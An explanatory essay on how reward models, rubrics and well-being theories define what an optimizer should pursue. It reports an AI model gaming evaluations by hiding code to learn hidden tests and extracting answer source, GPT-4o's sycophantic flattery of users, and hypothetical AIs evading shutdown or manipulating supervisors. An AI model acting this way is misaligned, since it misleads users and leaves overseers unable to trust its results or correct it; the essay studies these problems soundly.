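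A reward model that trains slowly can still define a good answer well. The squeezed scores still put the best answer first, so best-of-n selection would work perfectly with them. With the less accurate reward models, true reward rose quickly but stopped rising sooner, and with longer training it could fall. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy does not determine how quickly training works, although it still matters for the final result.

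A reward model's high accuracy on an existing data set can be misleading if it is less accurate on answers from the language model it will train. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, one reward model had learned only from answers in an existing data set. It ranked 76 per cent of pairs from that data set correctly, but only 59 per cent of pairs written by the language model it was going to train. Reward models with this pattern trained language models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, even though their accuracy on pairs from the data set was among the highest in the experiment.

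*RewardBench 2* is a test of 1,865 questions, most of which ask a reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models on it and also used each one to choose the best of 16 answers on other tasks. The models' scores on the test had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on those tasks, which is good evidence that accuracy predicts usefulness when the search is mild. Choosing from 16 answers corresponds to a d of only 1.35, well before the peak in the made-up example above.

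The test was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 of the reward models. Those that scored between about 50 and 68 on the test were all about equally useful. But some of the highest-scoring ones hardly helped, because they were built from a different starting model than the one in training. This could happen even when those two models had been developed from the same base. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

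Tests of reward models can also become targets. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the old version.

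### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company's definition of a good answer went wrong.

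OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, so the signal is informative about ordinary answers. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is better for them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

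The update passed nearly all of OpenAI's checks before release. It did well on test questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on their impressions alone. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

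The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward signal because it relied on similar evidence. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the trial. The three molecule classifiers that learned from the same kind of data had the same weakness. The testers, who had a different standard, did notice a problem.

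OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. It said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the thumbs-up signal may have done harm only in combination with the others.

### Principles, rubrics and automatic checks

A reward model's definition of a good answer is hidden in millions or billions of parameters, but some newer graders use definitions that people can read. Developers may write down general principles and ask a language model which of two answers follows them better. They may also write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular kind of question, and have a language model mark each answer against it. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer or run the code against tests.

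Writing a principle down doesn't ensure that a trained model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the reward signals apparently encouraged it. OpenAI concluded that it also needs good tests of whether its models meet its stated goals.

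The language model that applies a principle or rubric can also make mistakes. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues, tested several language models as judges. In one part of the test, the judge had to pick which of four answers obeyed an exact instruction, such as to avoid the letter "u". Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 61.9 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4 only 41.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more reliable. But a developer who trained with such a judge would reward many answers that broke easily checked instructions.

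A short program can check without error that an answer avoids the letter "u", and Malik and colleagues used such programs to establish the right answers. However, "No." passes this check whatever the question, so they also read the answers that passed to make sure that obeying the instruction had not spoiled them. They also checked every mathematics question by hand, because programs often fail to find the final answer in a long solution. For questions about safety, GPT-4o applied a rubric, and they again checked every example themselves. Their test had fewer than 2,000 questions, and nobody could check by hand the millions of answers a language model writes during training.

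Exact checks are most useful when the agent can't affect them. An agent that writes and runs programs may be able to find out how the check works or interfere with it, unlike a model that only answers questions in words. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to show adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could do so.

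METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found behaviour close to this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR gave the model software tasks that ranged from short to very long to try to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, not how long the model can keep running.

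METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Its estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

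| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The time horizon is more than 20 times as long when "success" means passing the check as when it means doing the task as intended. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure could also be too harsh, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. From other tests and the general trend, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

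The tasks were part of an evaluation, so the results don't show how OpenAI trained the model or whether training had rewarded similar tricks. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But developers use the same sort of check as a reward in training, and a reward given for every pass would favour whichever method passes most often, even if that method is cheating.

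When training penalizes detected cheating, the detector becomes part of the definition of a good answer, and a model can score well either by working honestly or by cheating in ways the detector misses. METR was somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI could easily see GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. It also approved of OpenAI's policy of not training the model on what its written reasoning reveals, because such training could teach it to hide its intentions. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less of this behaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

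## Empowerment as a definition of helping people

An AI system trained on people's approval may learn to flatter them, and one that guesses what they want may guess wrong. Some researchers therefore propose that AI should increase people's power to get what they want, whatever that is. A locksmith who lets someone back into their house helps them without knowing what they plan to do there. The usual measure of this power is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005.

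### A door in a grid

Empowerment is the greatest mutual information that a person's next n actions can have with the state of the world after those actions. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give a formula equivalent to

max I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the current state, A is the sequence of actions and S′ is the resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions at random.

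If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Suppose two rooms of four squares each lie side by side, with a door between them. A person next to the door has three moves, and on each one can step to a neighbouring square or stay put. With the door closed, they can finish on any of the four squares in their own room, so their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the door open, they can also reach every square in the other room, which raises it to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment will therefore open the door without having to know whether they want to leave.

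A state counts only if the person's own actions determine whether they reach it. If a machine dropped the person on one of the eight squares at random, they could end up on any of them, but their empowerment would be 0.

The definition fits many ordinary cases of help. Giving someone a key, a wheelchair ramp, money or a new skill usually increases what they can bring about, and locking them up reduces it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) compares two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. The person with the key has more empowerment, even if they choose to stay.

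The maximum is hard to compute in realistic settings, so researchers often use *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information calculated from how the person actually behaves. It can't exceed the entropy of the person's actions, so someone who always walks straight to the kitchen has an effective empowerment of 0, even if every other room is open to them. An assistant could raise it by making them less sure where to go.

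### Options that nobody wants

Suppose that the assistant leaves the door shut and gives the person a dial that has 1,024 positions and controls nothing. They can set it to any position in one move and still have time to reach any of the four squares in their room. There are therefore 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 possible final states, and their empowerment is 12 bits. Opening the door instead would have given them only 3 bits. An assistant maximizing empowerment would do both if it could, but it would start with the dial if its time were limited.

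The designer could exclude the dial's position from the state. Yang and colleagues do something similar in their experiments by estimating empowerment from people's positions alone. But the definition then depends largely on the choice of which differences count, as the Flesch formula depended on the human counter's judgment.

Empowerment also ignores whether the person knows what their actions do. Suppose the door has a combination lock with a million settings, and the person can enter any combination in one move. One of those moves opens the door, so the squares beyond it count as reachable if there is time to walk to them. Telling the person the combination does not increase their empowerment, although it may be the help they need.

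### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to assistants that complete a programmer's code. These assistants often write a long block that begins well and then does something the programmer didn't intend. When the next piece of code is predictable, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the result. Ellis and colleagues therefore trained an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer probably has a decision to make.

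Their method requires no ratings from people. They cut existing programs at random points and trained the assistant to write the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability p. Specifically, −log₂ p had to be below a threshold. A threshold of 0.32 allows continuations with a probability above about 0.8, and a threshold of 4 allows those above 1/16. The programs were a language model's attempts at 4,138 competition problems, written by Gemma-3-27B-it.

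The same language model then simulated the programmer on 554 new problems, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and adding its own code. The table gives the results for an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a language model writes one at a time.

| Assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on predictable continuations | 17.6% | 67.0% |
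| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% |
| Untrained, no limit | 6.4% | 38.3% |

Ellis and colleagues also ran a study with 18 people. Each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was the new assistant, and the other was the untrained model with a limit of 20 tokens. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy the new assistant more in practice. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person compared with 333), and people accepted 8.1 per cent of them compared with 6.2 per cent and deleted less of what they had accepted. More people found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference was not statistically significant.

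This is reasonable evidence that assistants should stop at decisions, though all the problems were small programming exercises. It is little evidence about maximizing empowerment, because the assistant never searched for ways to do so. Ellis and colleagues connect their method to effective empowerment through the entropy of the programmer's next step, which is an upper limit on effective empowerment. A confusing, half-finished line of code would also raise that entropy by making the next step hard to predict. Training did not reward their assistant for writing such lines, because it only learned to imitate continuations from existing programs.

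### One person's options at another's expense

Yang and colleagues tested what happens to people the assistant isn't trying to help. In their simulations, a user and a bystander walk around a grid of 25 squares with walls and boxes. Each has a goal square, and a new one appears when they reach it. The assistant can move boxes out of the way. In one version it learned to maximize the user's effective empowerment over the next three moves, and in another it learned to serve the user's inferred goal. Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if their empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

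| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Serving the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there.

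The bystander's options resemble a feature that the objective leaves out in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but optimization didn't always reduce them. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. They also suggest that the assistant that maximized empowerment had little reason to freeze the bystander because their estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The assistant that served the user's goal, by contrast, seemed to treat those movements as interference. If they are right, some of the bystander's protection came from how empowerment was estimated, and a different estimate might remove it.

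An obvious fix is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on another 110 layouts. In 106 of them, maximizing the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander. Maximizing the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and did not change it significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't specify how much weight to give each person.

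### A measure based on possible goals

Adding up bits has another drawback. Going from two options to four counts for no more than going from half a million to a million. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure of human power that avoids this. They start from a list of possible goals, each of which is a set of states that someone might want to bring about. For each goal g, the AI estimates the probability V(g) that the person would achieve it if they had that goal. The estimate uses a model of how people really behave, with their habits and mistakes. With the exponent Heitzig and Potham prefer, the person's power is

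W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

Someone who can achieve any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, as in the grid. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability, so two certain goals give 1 bit, but four goals with a probability of 1/2 each give log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Telling someone the combination to a lock also increases their power on this measure, because it makes them more likely to achieve any goal behind the locked door.

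The AI's reward limits how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss. In the simplest version, the reward falls as the total of 1/X over all people rises, where X is the sum inside the logarithm for each person. If two people can each achieve four goals, the total is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If the AI reduces one of them to two goals, that person alone contributes 0.5, so the total stays above 0.5 however many goals the other gains. A plain sum of bits would favour the change if the other person could then achieve more than eight goals.

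Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from explicit requirements. For example, adding an unachievable goal to the list must not change a person's power, and a person's total power across two unrelated situations must be the sum of their power in each. Only formulas of this form meet these and several other requirements, and they can differ only in their unit and their exponent, which must be greater than 1. Shannon's reasons singled out mutual information in a similar way. But Heitzig and Potham's requirements don't fix every part of the measure, and they call their method of discounting goals that take longer to achieve a "pragmatic choice".

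The measure still depends on the list of goals. If every position of the dial is a separate goal, the dial is as valuable as before. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, and such a list would probably leave out dial positions. They also advise against maximizing the measure completely, because of the risks of over-optimization. Their AI would instead choose its actions partly at random, favouring better ones.

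The measure counts every goal on the list, whether or not the person has it, so an AI can't raise the score simply by persuading people to want what they already have. That would be an easy way to raise a score based on satisfaction. But the measure doesn't protect people's goals. Taking a vow, having a child or giving away savings may reduce what a person can do later, so an AI that maximized their long-term power could have a reason to talk them out of it. Jacob Cannell, who had argued in 2022 that empowerment is almost all that AI alignment needs, later accepted that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to maximize their long-term potential. He added that any other goal for AI would raise the same difficulty, which parents also face with their children.

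### Byrnes's argument

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that this gap may be impossible to fill. Corrigibility means accepting correction, including being switched off. An AI could avoid being switched off by disabling the switch or by talking its supervisor out of using it. People would call the second method manipulation, but they would call it good advice if the supervisor was about to make a mistake. Byrnes doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between manipulation and good advice.

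He attributes the difficulty to people's ordinary view of free will as a first cause, one that nothing else causes. On this view, empowering someone means letting them achieve what they want, and manipulating them means that their action originates in someone else's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the result to Bob.

People's wants have causes, including hunger, upbringing and things they heard recently, and their long-term goals are partly undecided. An AI that understood people well would see their deepest desires as predictable results of circumstances, many of which it could change. Byrnes expects that a rule against undermining free will would barely restrain such an AI. He notes that people who become good at influencing others usually call what they do counsel or inspiration rather than manipulation.

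Byrnes thinks these concepts probably have no True Name (Wentworth's term for a formulation that withstands optimization), or at least none useful for AI alignment. He calls this his current guess and bases it largely on a survey of proposed definitions.

### Proposed lines between counsel and manipulation

In 2024, Max Harms suggested a stopgap: penalizing an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. He acknowledged that this would discourage the AI from even having a conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that facts often change only people's plans, not their values. The AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, but it couldn't tell them harrowing stories about pigs to make them care more about pigs. Byrnes agreed that he might have overstated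 the objection, but said he had no idea how to train the kind of AI he studies to distinguish between changing plans and changing values.

An AI could provide information without preferring that people form any particular goals as a result. Byrnes finds this close to the ordinary concept but too restrictive, because a good teacher notices confusion and works hard to correct it. Beliefs and desires are too entangled for the AI to aim at one without affecting the other. As a compromise, a commenter suggested that the AI try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not try to make them accept the conclusion. This would allow a good deal of teaching, though the AI would still have to choose which arguments to explain.

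Another commenter thought that people could draw the line well enough themselves by telling an AI to avoid anything they would consider manipulation and to report doubtful cases. A critic replied that if the AI also wanted a world full of pink ponies, it would look for whatever influence produced the most ponies without the user objecting, and might steer the user away from awkward questions. The commenter answered that an AI that genuinely wanted to avoid manipulation would use all its intelligence to recognize it. They disagree about whether the user's standard would be the AI's own goal or only a test it has to pass. If it is only a test, the AI could look for manipulation that passes, which is also a weakness of the cheating detectors that developers use in training.

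Abram Demski proposes calling a change of mind legitimate if the person would have deferred beforehand to the opinion it leads to. Most people would not defer to opinions they would form while drunk or deceived, and many refuse heroin because they don't trust the desire it would create. The definition explains why a brainwashed person's later approval doesn't excuse the brainwashing. But Demski expects legitimacy to be as complex as human values.

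A commenter described, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center. Roughly, the AI may take an action only if the person's possible future selves approve of it on the whole, including those who would exist if the AI had acted differently. Suppose an advertisement could persuade anyone to fill the world with paperclips. The AI may not show it, because almost all the future selves who never saw it would object. It is hard to decide how much weight each future gets. If one experience would make someone care more about cats and nothing would have the opposite effect, the weights determine how far the AI may push that person toward caring about cats. The commenter expected the proposal to give terrible results for extremely capable AI if it relied only on future humans.

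### Whether a definition is possible

Wentworth argued in reply to Byrnes that a True Name does exist. A general intelligence solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on the others, the system would keep losing track of its overall aim. Any intelligence that works well must therefore have some way of stopping its parts from manipulating one another, and there may be one natural way to do it. Byrnes answered that a person working on a subproblem just keeps the larger goal in mind, and that he saw nothing new in this for AI. Wentworth admitted that his argument doesn't identify the concept. Even if he is right, a rule that keeps the parts of one mind working towards a shared goal might not protect a person whose goals are still forming.

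Byrnes's argument doesn't show that a definition is impossible. Carnap's method is meant for confused concepts, and Byrnes himself says that many ideas in intuitive physics correspond to exact ones in real physics. He told a commenter that he discussed free will partly to make readers doubt that "manipulation" must correspond to anything, and that his main argument was the survey. The survey covers only the definitions proposed so far. Some of his objections also concern training rather than definition. For example, he considers defining manipulation as pushing people away from what they would conclude after ideal reflection. He has doubts about whether that is well defined, but he sets it aside because he doesn't know how to give an AI that aim.

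The formulas for empowerment illustrate part of his worry. A person's effective empowerment is always 0 to an observer who can predict everything they will do. The original definition avoids this by treating every action as one the person might take, but it ignores why they take it, so someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips can have as much empowerment as before.

Undecided goals are a more serious obstacle. Suppose one honest conversation would lead a person to devote their life to music, another would lead them to medicine, and they would be glad either way. If nothing about the person makes either outcome the correct one, no definition can identify a correct outcome. But a definition could still permit both conversations and rule out Bob's lie about the button, which is all Carnap asked for.

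Unclear cases like these would matter with a powerful optimizer, because it would look for the most effective influence the definition permits and could combine many small steps that each look like advice. Security engineers can safely be too strict when they measure a leak, but a designer who was equally strict about manipulation would rule out much of the help the definition was supposed to describe. An AI that had to leave people's goals completely unchanged could hardly teach them anything important.

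## Happiness and the best possible life

Researchers turned to empowerment partly so that they wouldn't have to define what is good for people. Philosophers have tried to define it directly and usually call it well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as what is "ultimately good for a person". Money is at most a means to it, but pleasure or friendship might be part of it.

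### Three accounts that mostly agree

Most discussions of well-being start by dividing accounts of it into three kinds, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this division but acknowledges that it has become standard.

- Hedonism holds that the best life for someone is the happiest one, which usually means the one with the most pleasure and the least pain.
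- Desire theories hold that the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils their desires.
- Objective list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), typical items are success, friendship, knowledge, virtuous behaviour and health.

Each account is the start of an explicatum for "a good life", and all of them do well on ordinary cases. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), Scott Alexander compares a millionaire who spends his days hiking and playing with his children to a prisoner with chronic pain. The prisoner has less pleasure, can't get what he most wants, and lacks health and company, so he is worse off under every account.

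The three accounts usually agree because the same things often count as good or bad under all of them. Friendship is on most lists of what makes a life good, most people want friends, and people usually enjoy their friends' company. Illness hurts and gets in the way of people's plans. Someone choosing between two jobs or two hospitals will therefore usually reach the same answer with any of the three accounts.

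In a few ordinary cases, a person can have pleasure without getting what he wants. Suppose a man's friends secretly despise him and he never finds out. His life contains as much pleasure as if they were sincere, but he doesn't have the friendship he wanted. Such cases are uncommon because few people could keep up the pretence for a lifetime.

### What each account would have an optimizer produce

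In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a possible result of pursuing pleasure. He imagined a machine that stimulates people's brains so that they feel they are writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached. Nozick asked whether readers would plug in for life and argued that they had reasons to refuse, because people want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the experience alone isn't enough.

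An optimizer that maximizes pleasure would value the imaginary novel in Nozick's machine only as a source of pleasure, so it would replace the novel with direct stimulation if that produced more. If its goal were to maximize the total pleasure in the world, it could go further. Alexander's examples are a universe full of rats on heroin and one in which all matter has become euphoric nervous tissue. Hedonism alone doesn't imply the goal of maximizing total pleasure, because it is only a theory of what makes a life good for the one who lives it. That goal also requires a rule for adding up lives, such as the utilitarian rule of maximizing total well-being.

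Digital minds might gain the most from such a rule. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that mass-produced digital minds could benefit enormously from few resources, which would give them much stronger claims to those resources than any human has.

If well-being is defined as the fulfillment of desires, an optimizer can increase it by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, and the second may be far easier. Parfit imagined someone offering to improve your life by addicting you to a drug. You would wake every morning with an intense desire for an injection, and you would always have a supply, but the injections would give you no pleasure. If well-being is the sum of fulfilled desires, the addiction would improve your life a great deal. Parfit preferred versions based on which whole life a person would rather have. These avoid the drug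 problem, since most people would rather not be addicted, but an optimizer could also change what kind of life people prefer. A designer could prevent this by counting only the desires people have now, but the optimizer would then ignore anything they came to want later.

A list leaves out less, but it can still fail as a goal, depending on how one combines the items. Suppose a unit of friendship takes four times the resources of a unit of knowledge, and the optimizer has enough resources for 100 units of knowledge. If the score is the sum of the two, the optimizer produces 100 units of knowledge and no friendship. If the score is their product, it puts half its resources into each and produces 50 units of knowledge and 12.5 of friendship.

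Multiplying the items keeps all of them in the result, but the optimizer will still look for the easiest thing that counts as each. For example, someone who has memorized billions of digits of pi knows a great many truths, and two simple programs that exchange greetings forever might meet a careless definition of friendship. "Knowledge" and "friendship" are informal concepts too, and each needs an explicatum that remains adequate when an optimizer searches for the easiest way to satisfy it.

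The table shows how each account would judge the other accounts' best outcomes.

| Outcome | Pleasure | Satisfied desires | List of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from a painful illness | Better | Better | Better |
| A lifetime of euphoria in a tank | Best | Bad for anyone who wants a real life | Bad |
| A craving with an endless supply | No gain | Best | Bad |
| The cheapest versions of friendship and knowledge | Little gain | Little gain | Best |

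Some people accept what their account implies. One commenter on Alexander's essay said he cared only about the quality of his own experiences. Another replied that he himself cared about the world outside his mind, and thought Nozick's example showed this, even if he couldn't define exactly what he cared about.

### Why correlated measures separate at the top

Part of the disagreement about extreme cases is statistical. Greg Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, observes that the players with the fastest tennis serves are very good but aren't the best players of their time, and that the richest people tend to be clever but aren't the cleverest. Lewis thinks trade-offs are common (practising the serve too much might harm the rest of a player's game, for example) but that the pattern would appear without them.

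In his simplest model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. For every 10 people about four standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are roughly 430 who are about three above. The most conscientious of the 10 will probably be about 1.5 standard deviations above average on that trait, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 430 will probably be about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest person is therefore more likely to come from the larger group, even though more intelligence always helps.

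The same thing happens with two measures of a good life. If they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, a life that is four standard deviations above average on one is expected to be 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 standard deviations above average on the other. (Lewis's example has an expected value of 2 instead of 3.2, which requires a correlation of 0.5. He describes this as an R-squared of 0.5, but it is an R-squared of 0.25.) Among a million lives, the best on the first measure will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. Its expected score on the second is 3.9, and about fifty of the other lives will score higher than that.

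The regressional form of Goodhart's law is fairly mild, since a life that ranks fifty-first out of a million is hardly a disaster. It can explain why the happiest life by one measure isn't quite the happiest by another, but not why a life that is ideal by one account can be terrible by another. Alexander noticed this himself, writing that people with an exceptional grip still have rather strong arms, whereas a universe of euphoric tissue is abominable from a religious point of view, rather than second-best.

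He suggested a different picture, the railway map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of them. Beyond West Oakland, the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

The map fits the optimizer better than the correlation does, because a correlation of 0.8 would describe only the lives people actually lead. In those lives, the same friendships and successes give pleasure, fulfil desires and appear on the objective list. Direct brain stimulation produces pleasure without friendships or successes, so the correlation doesn't predict how such a life would score on the other accounts. This is an extremal failure, like that of the Flesch formula.

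### Life evaluation and flourishing

National surveys show how much depends on the choice of measure, even without an optimizer. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the latest World Happiness Report, ranks 147 countries by life evaluation. People rate their current life from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best life possible for them. Finland comes first with an average of 7.76, followed by Iceland, Denmark, Costa Rica, Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands, Israel, Luxembourg and Switzerland.

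The leading countries are very different when people are asked whether they laughed, enjoyed themselves or did something interesting the day before, instead of how they evaluate their lives. Six of the top ten for these positive emotions are in Latin America, two in Southeast Asia, one in sub-Saharan Africa and only one in Western Europe. Afghanistan is last on both measures, so the rankings match at the bottom but differ at the top, much as Alexander described. He used Finland as an example of high life evaluation with few positive emotions and Costa Rica as an example of the reverse. That contrast has faded, since Costa Rica now ranks fourth in life evaluation with a score of 7.44.

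*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader measure, the average of people's answers to twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. It surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. Only two of the ten countries with the highest life evaluation, Sweden and Israel, are in the study. The table lists every country in the top five of the 22 on either measure.

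| Country | Life evaluation | Rank among the 22 | Flourishing | Rank among the 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7.26 | 1 | 7.10 | 13 |
| Israel | 7.19 | 2 | 7.87 | 2 |
| Mexico | 6.97 | 3 | 7.64 | 4 |
| Australia | 6.92 | 4 | 7.01 | 16 |
| Germany | 6.88 | 5 | 7.01 | 17 |
| Poland | 6.77 | 7 | 7.55 | 5 |
| Philippines | 6.21 | 12 | 7.71 | 3 |
| Indonesia | 5.62 | 14 | 8.10 | 1 |

Indonesia has the highest flourishing score of the 22 countries but ranks only 87th of 147 in life evaluation. Egypt has the lowest life evaluation of the 22 and ranks seventh in flourishing. Across the 22 countries, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.06, or about −0.09 without the questions on financial security. Indonesia is therefore a poor example of correlated measures diverging at the extremes, because these two are hardly correlated at all.

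Some of this may be due to how people answer surveys. Two of the twelve questions ask for agreement with flattering statements, such as "I always act to promote good in all circumstances", and cultures may differ in how readily people agree. The countries are also few and deliberately varied. Within a country, the twelve answers are correlated. The consistency figures that VanderWeele and colleagues report imply an average correlation between pairs of answers of roughly 0.2 in Kenya and 0.7 in Hong Kong. So the idea that the parts of a good life are correlated is fairly sound within a country but doesn't carry over to comparisons between countries.

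Small changes in what one counts also shift countries' rankings considerably. Without the financial questions, Sweden falls from 13th to 18th in flourishing and Brazil rises from 15th to 9th. VanderWeele and colleagues say there is no unique way to divide up a good life, and they publish both versions. Helliwell and colleagues avoid combining several factors into an index because the index would reflect their own judgments about what to include. They prefer to ask people to judge their own lives, though using that one question as the measure is also a judgment.

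In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Alexey Guzey denies that the parts of happiness go together at all. He argues that the most meaningful life is a constant struggle against adversity, and that people must give up a unit of positive emotion for every unit of meaning they gain. This is hard to reconcile with the correlations within countries if it is meant to apply to people in general. It is more plausible as a claim about one person's choices, since someone who spends an evening on a difficult cause can't spend it at a party.

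The trade-off between meaning and pleasure could also appear among the best lives even if the two go together overall. A commenter on Lewis's essay gives the example of American college admission tests. Math and verbal scores are positively correlated in the whole population but negatively correlated within a single college, because a college mostly admits people with similar totals. Similarly, among lives that are about equally excellent, more of one good tends to mean less of another, and an optimizer makes its final choices among such lives.

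### When the concept gives no verdict

Calling a universe of euphoric tissue a failure assumes that it falls short of the ordinary concept of a good life. Perhaps the concept doesn't cover such a case. The definition would then have nothing to diverge from, and the regret would be undefined rather than large.

Alexander explains how this could happen by imagining a child who learns the word "happy" from examples. Her father points to the millionaire and says he must be happy, and her mother says the prisoner must be sad. She can't tell from these examples whether the word refers to positive emotion or to satisfaction with life, because the two go together in all of them. Another child could learn from the same examples but weigh emotion and satisfaction differently. One child might rate Finland 5 and Costa Rica 4, while the other rates Finland 4.5 and Costa Rica 5. They might agree on 99.9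 per cent of the questions they ever discuss and never notice the difference. Neither has misunderstood the word, so its meaning doesn't settle which country is happier.

One comment on his essay makes the problem worse by quoting Wei Dai's example of a robot that pictures the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and wants fewer of them to be blue. Since the world isn't a grid, it is hard to say what the robot really wants. People who care about the total amount of happiness in the universe may be in the same position if no such total exists.

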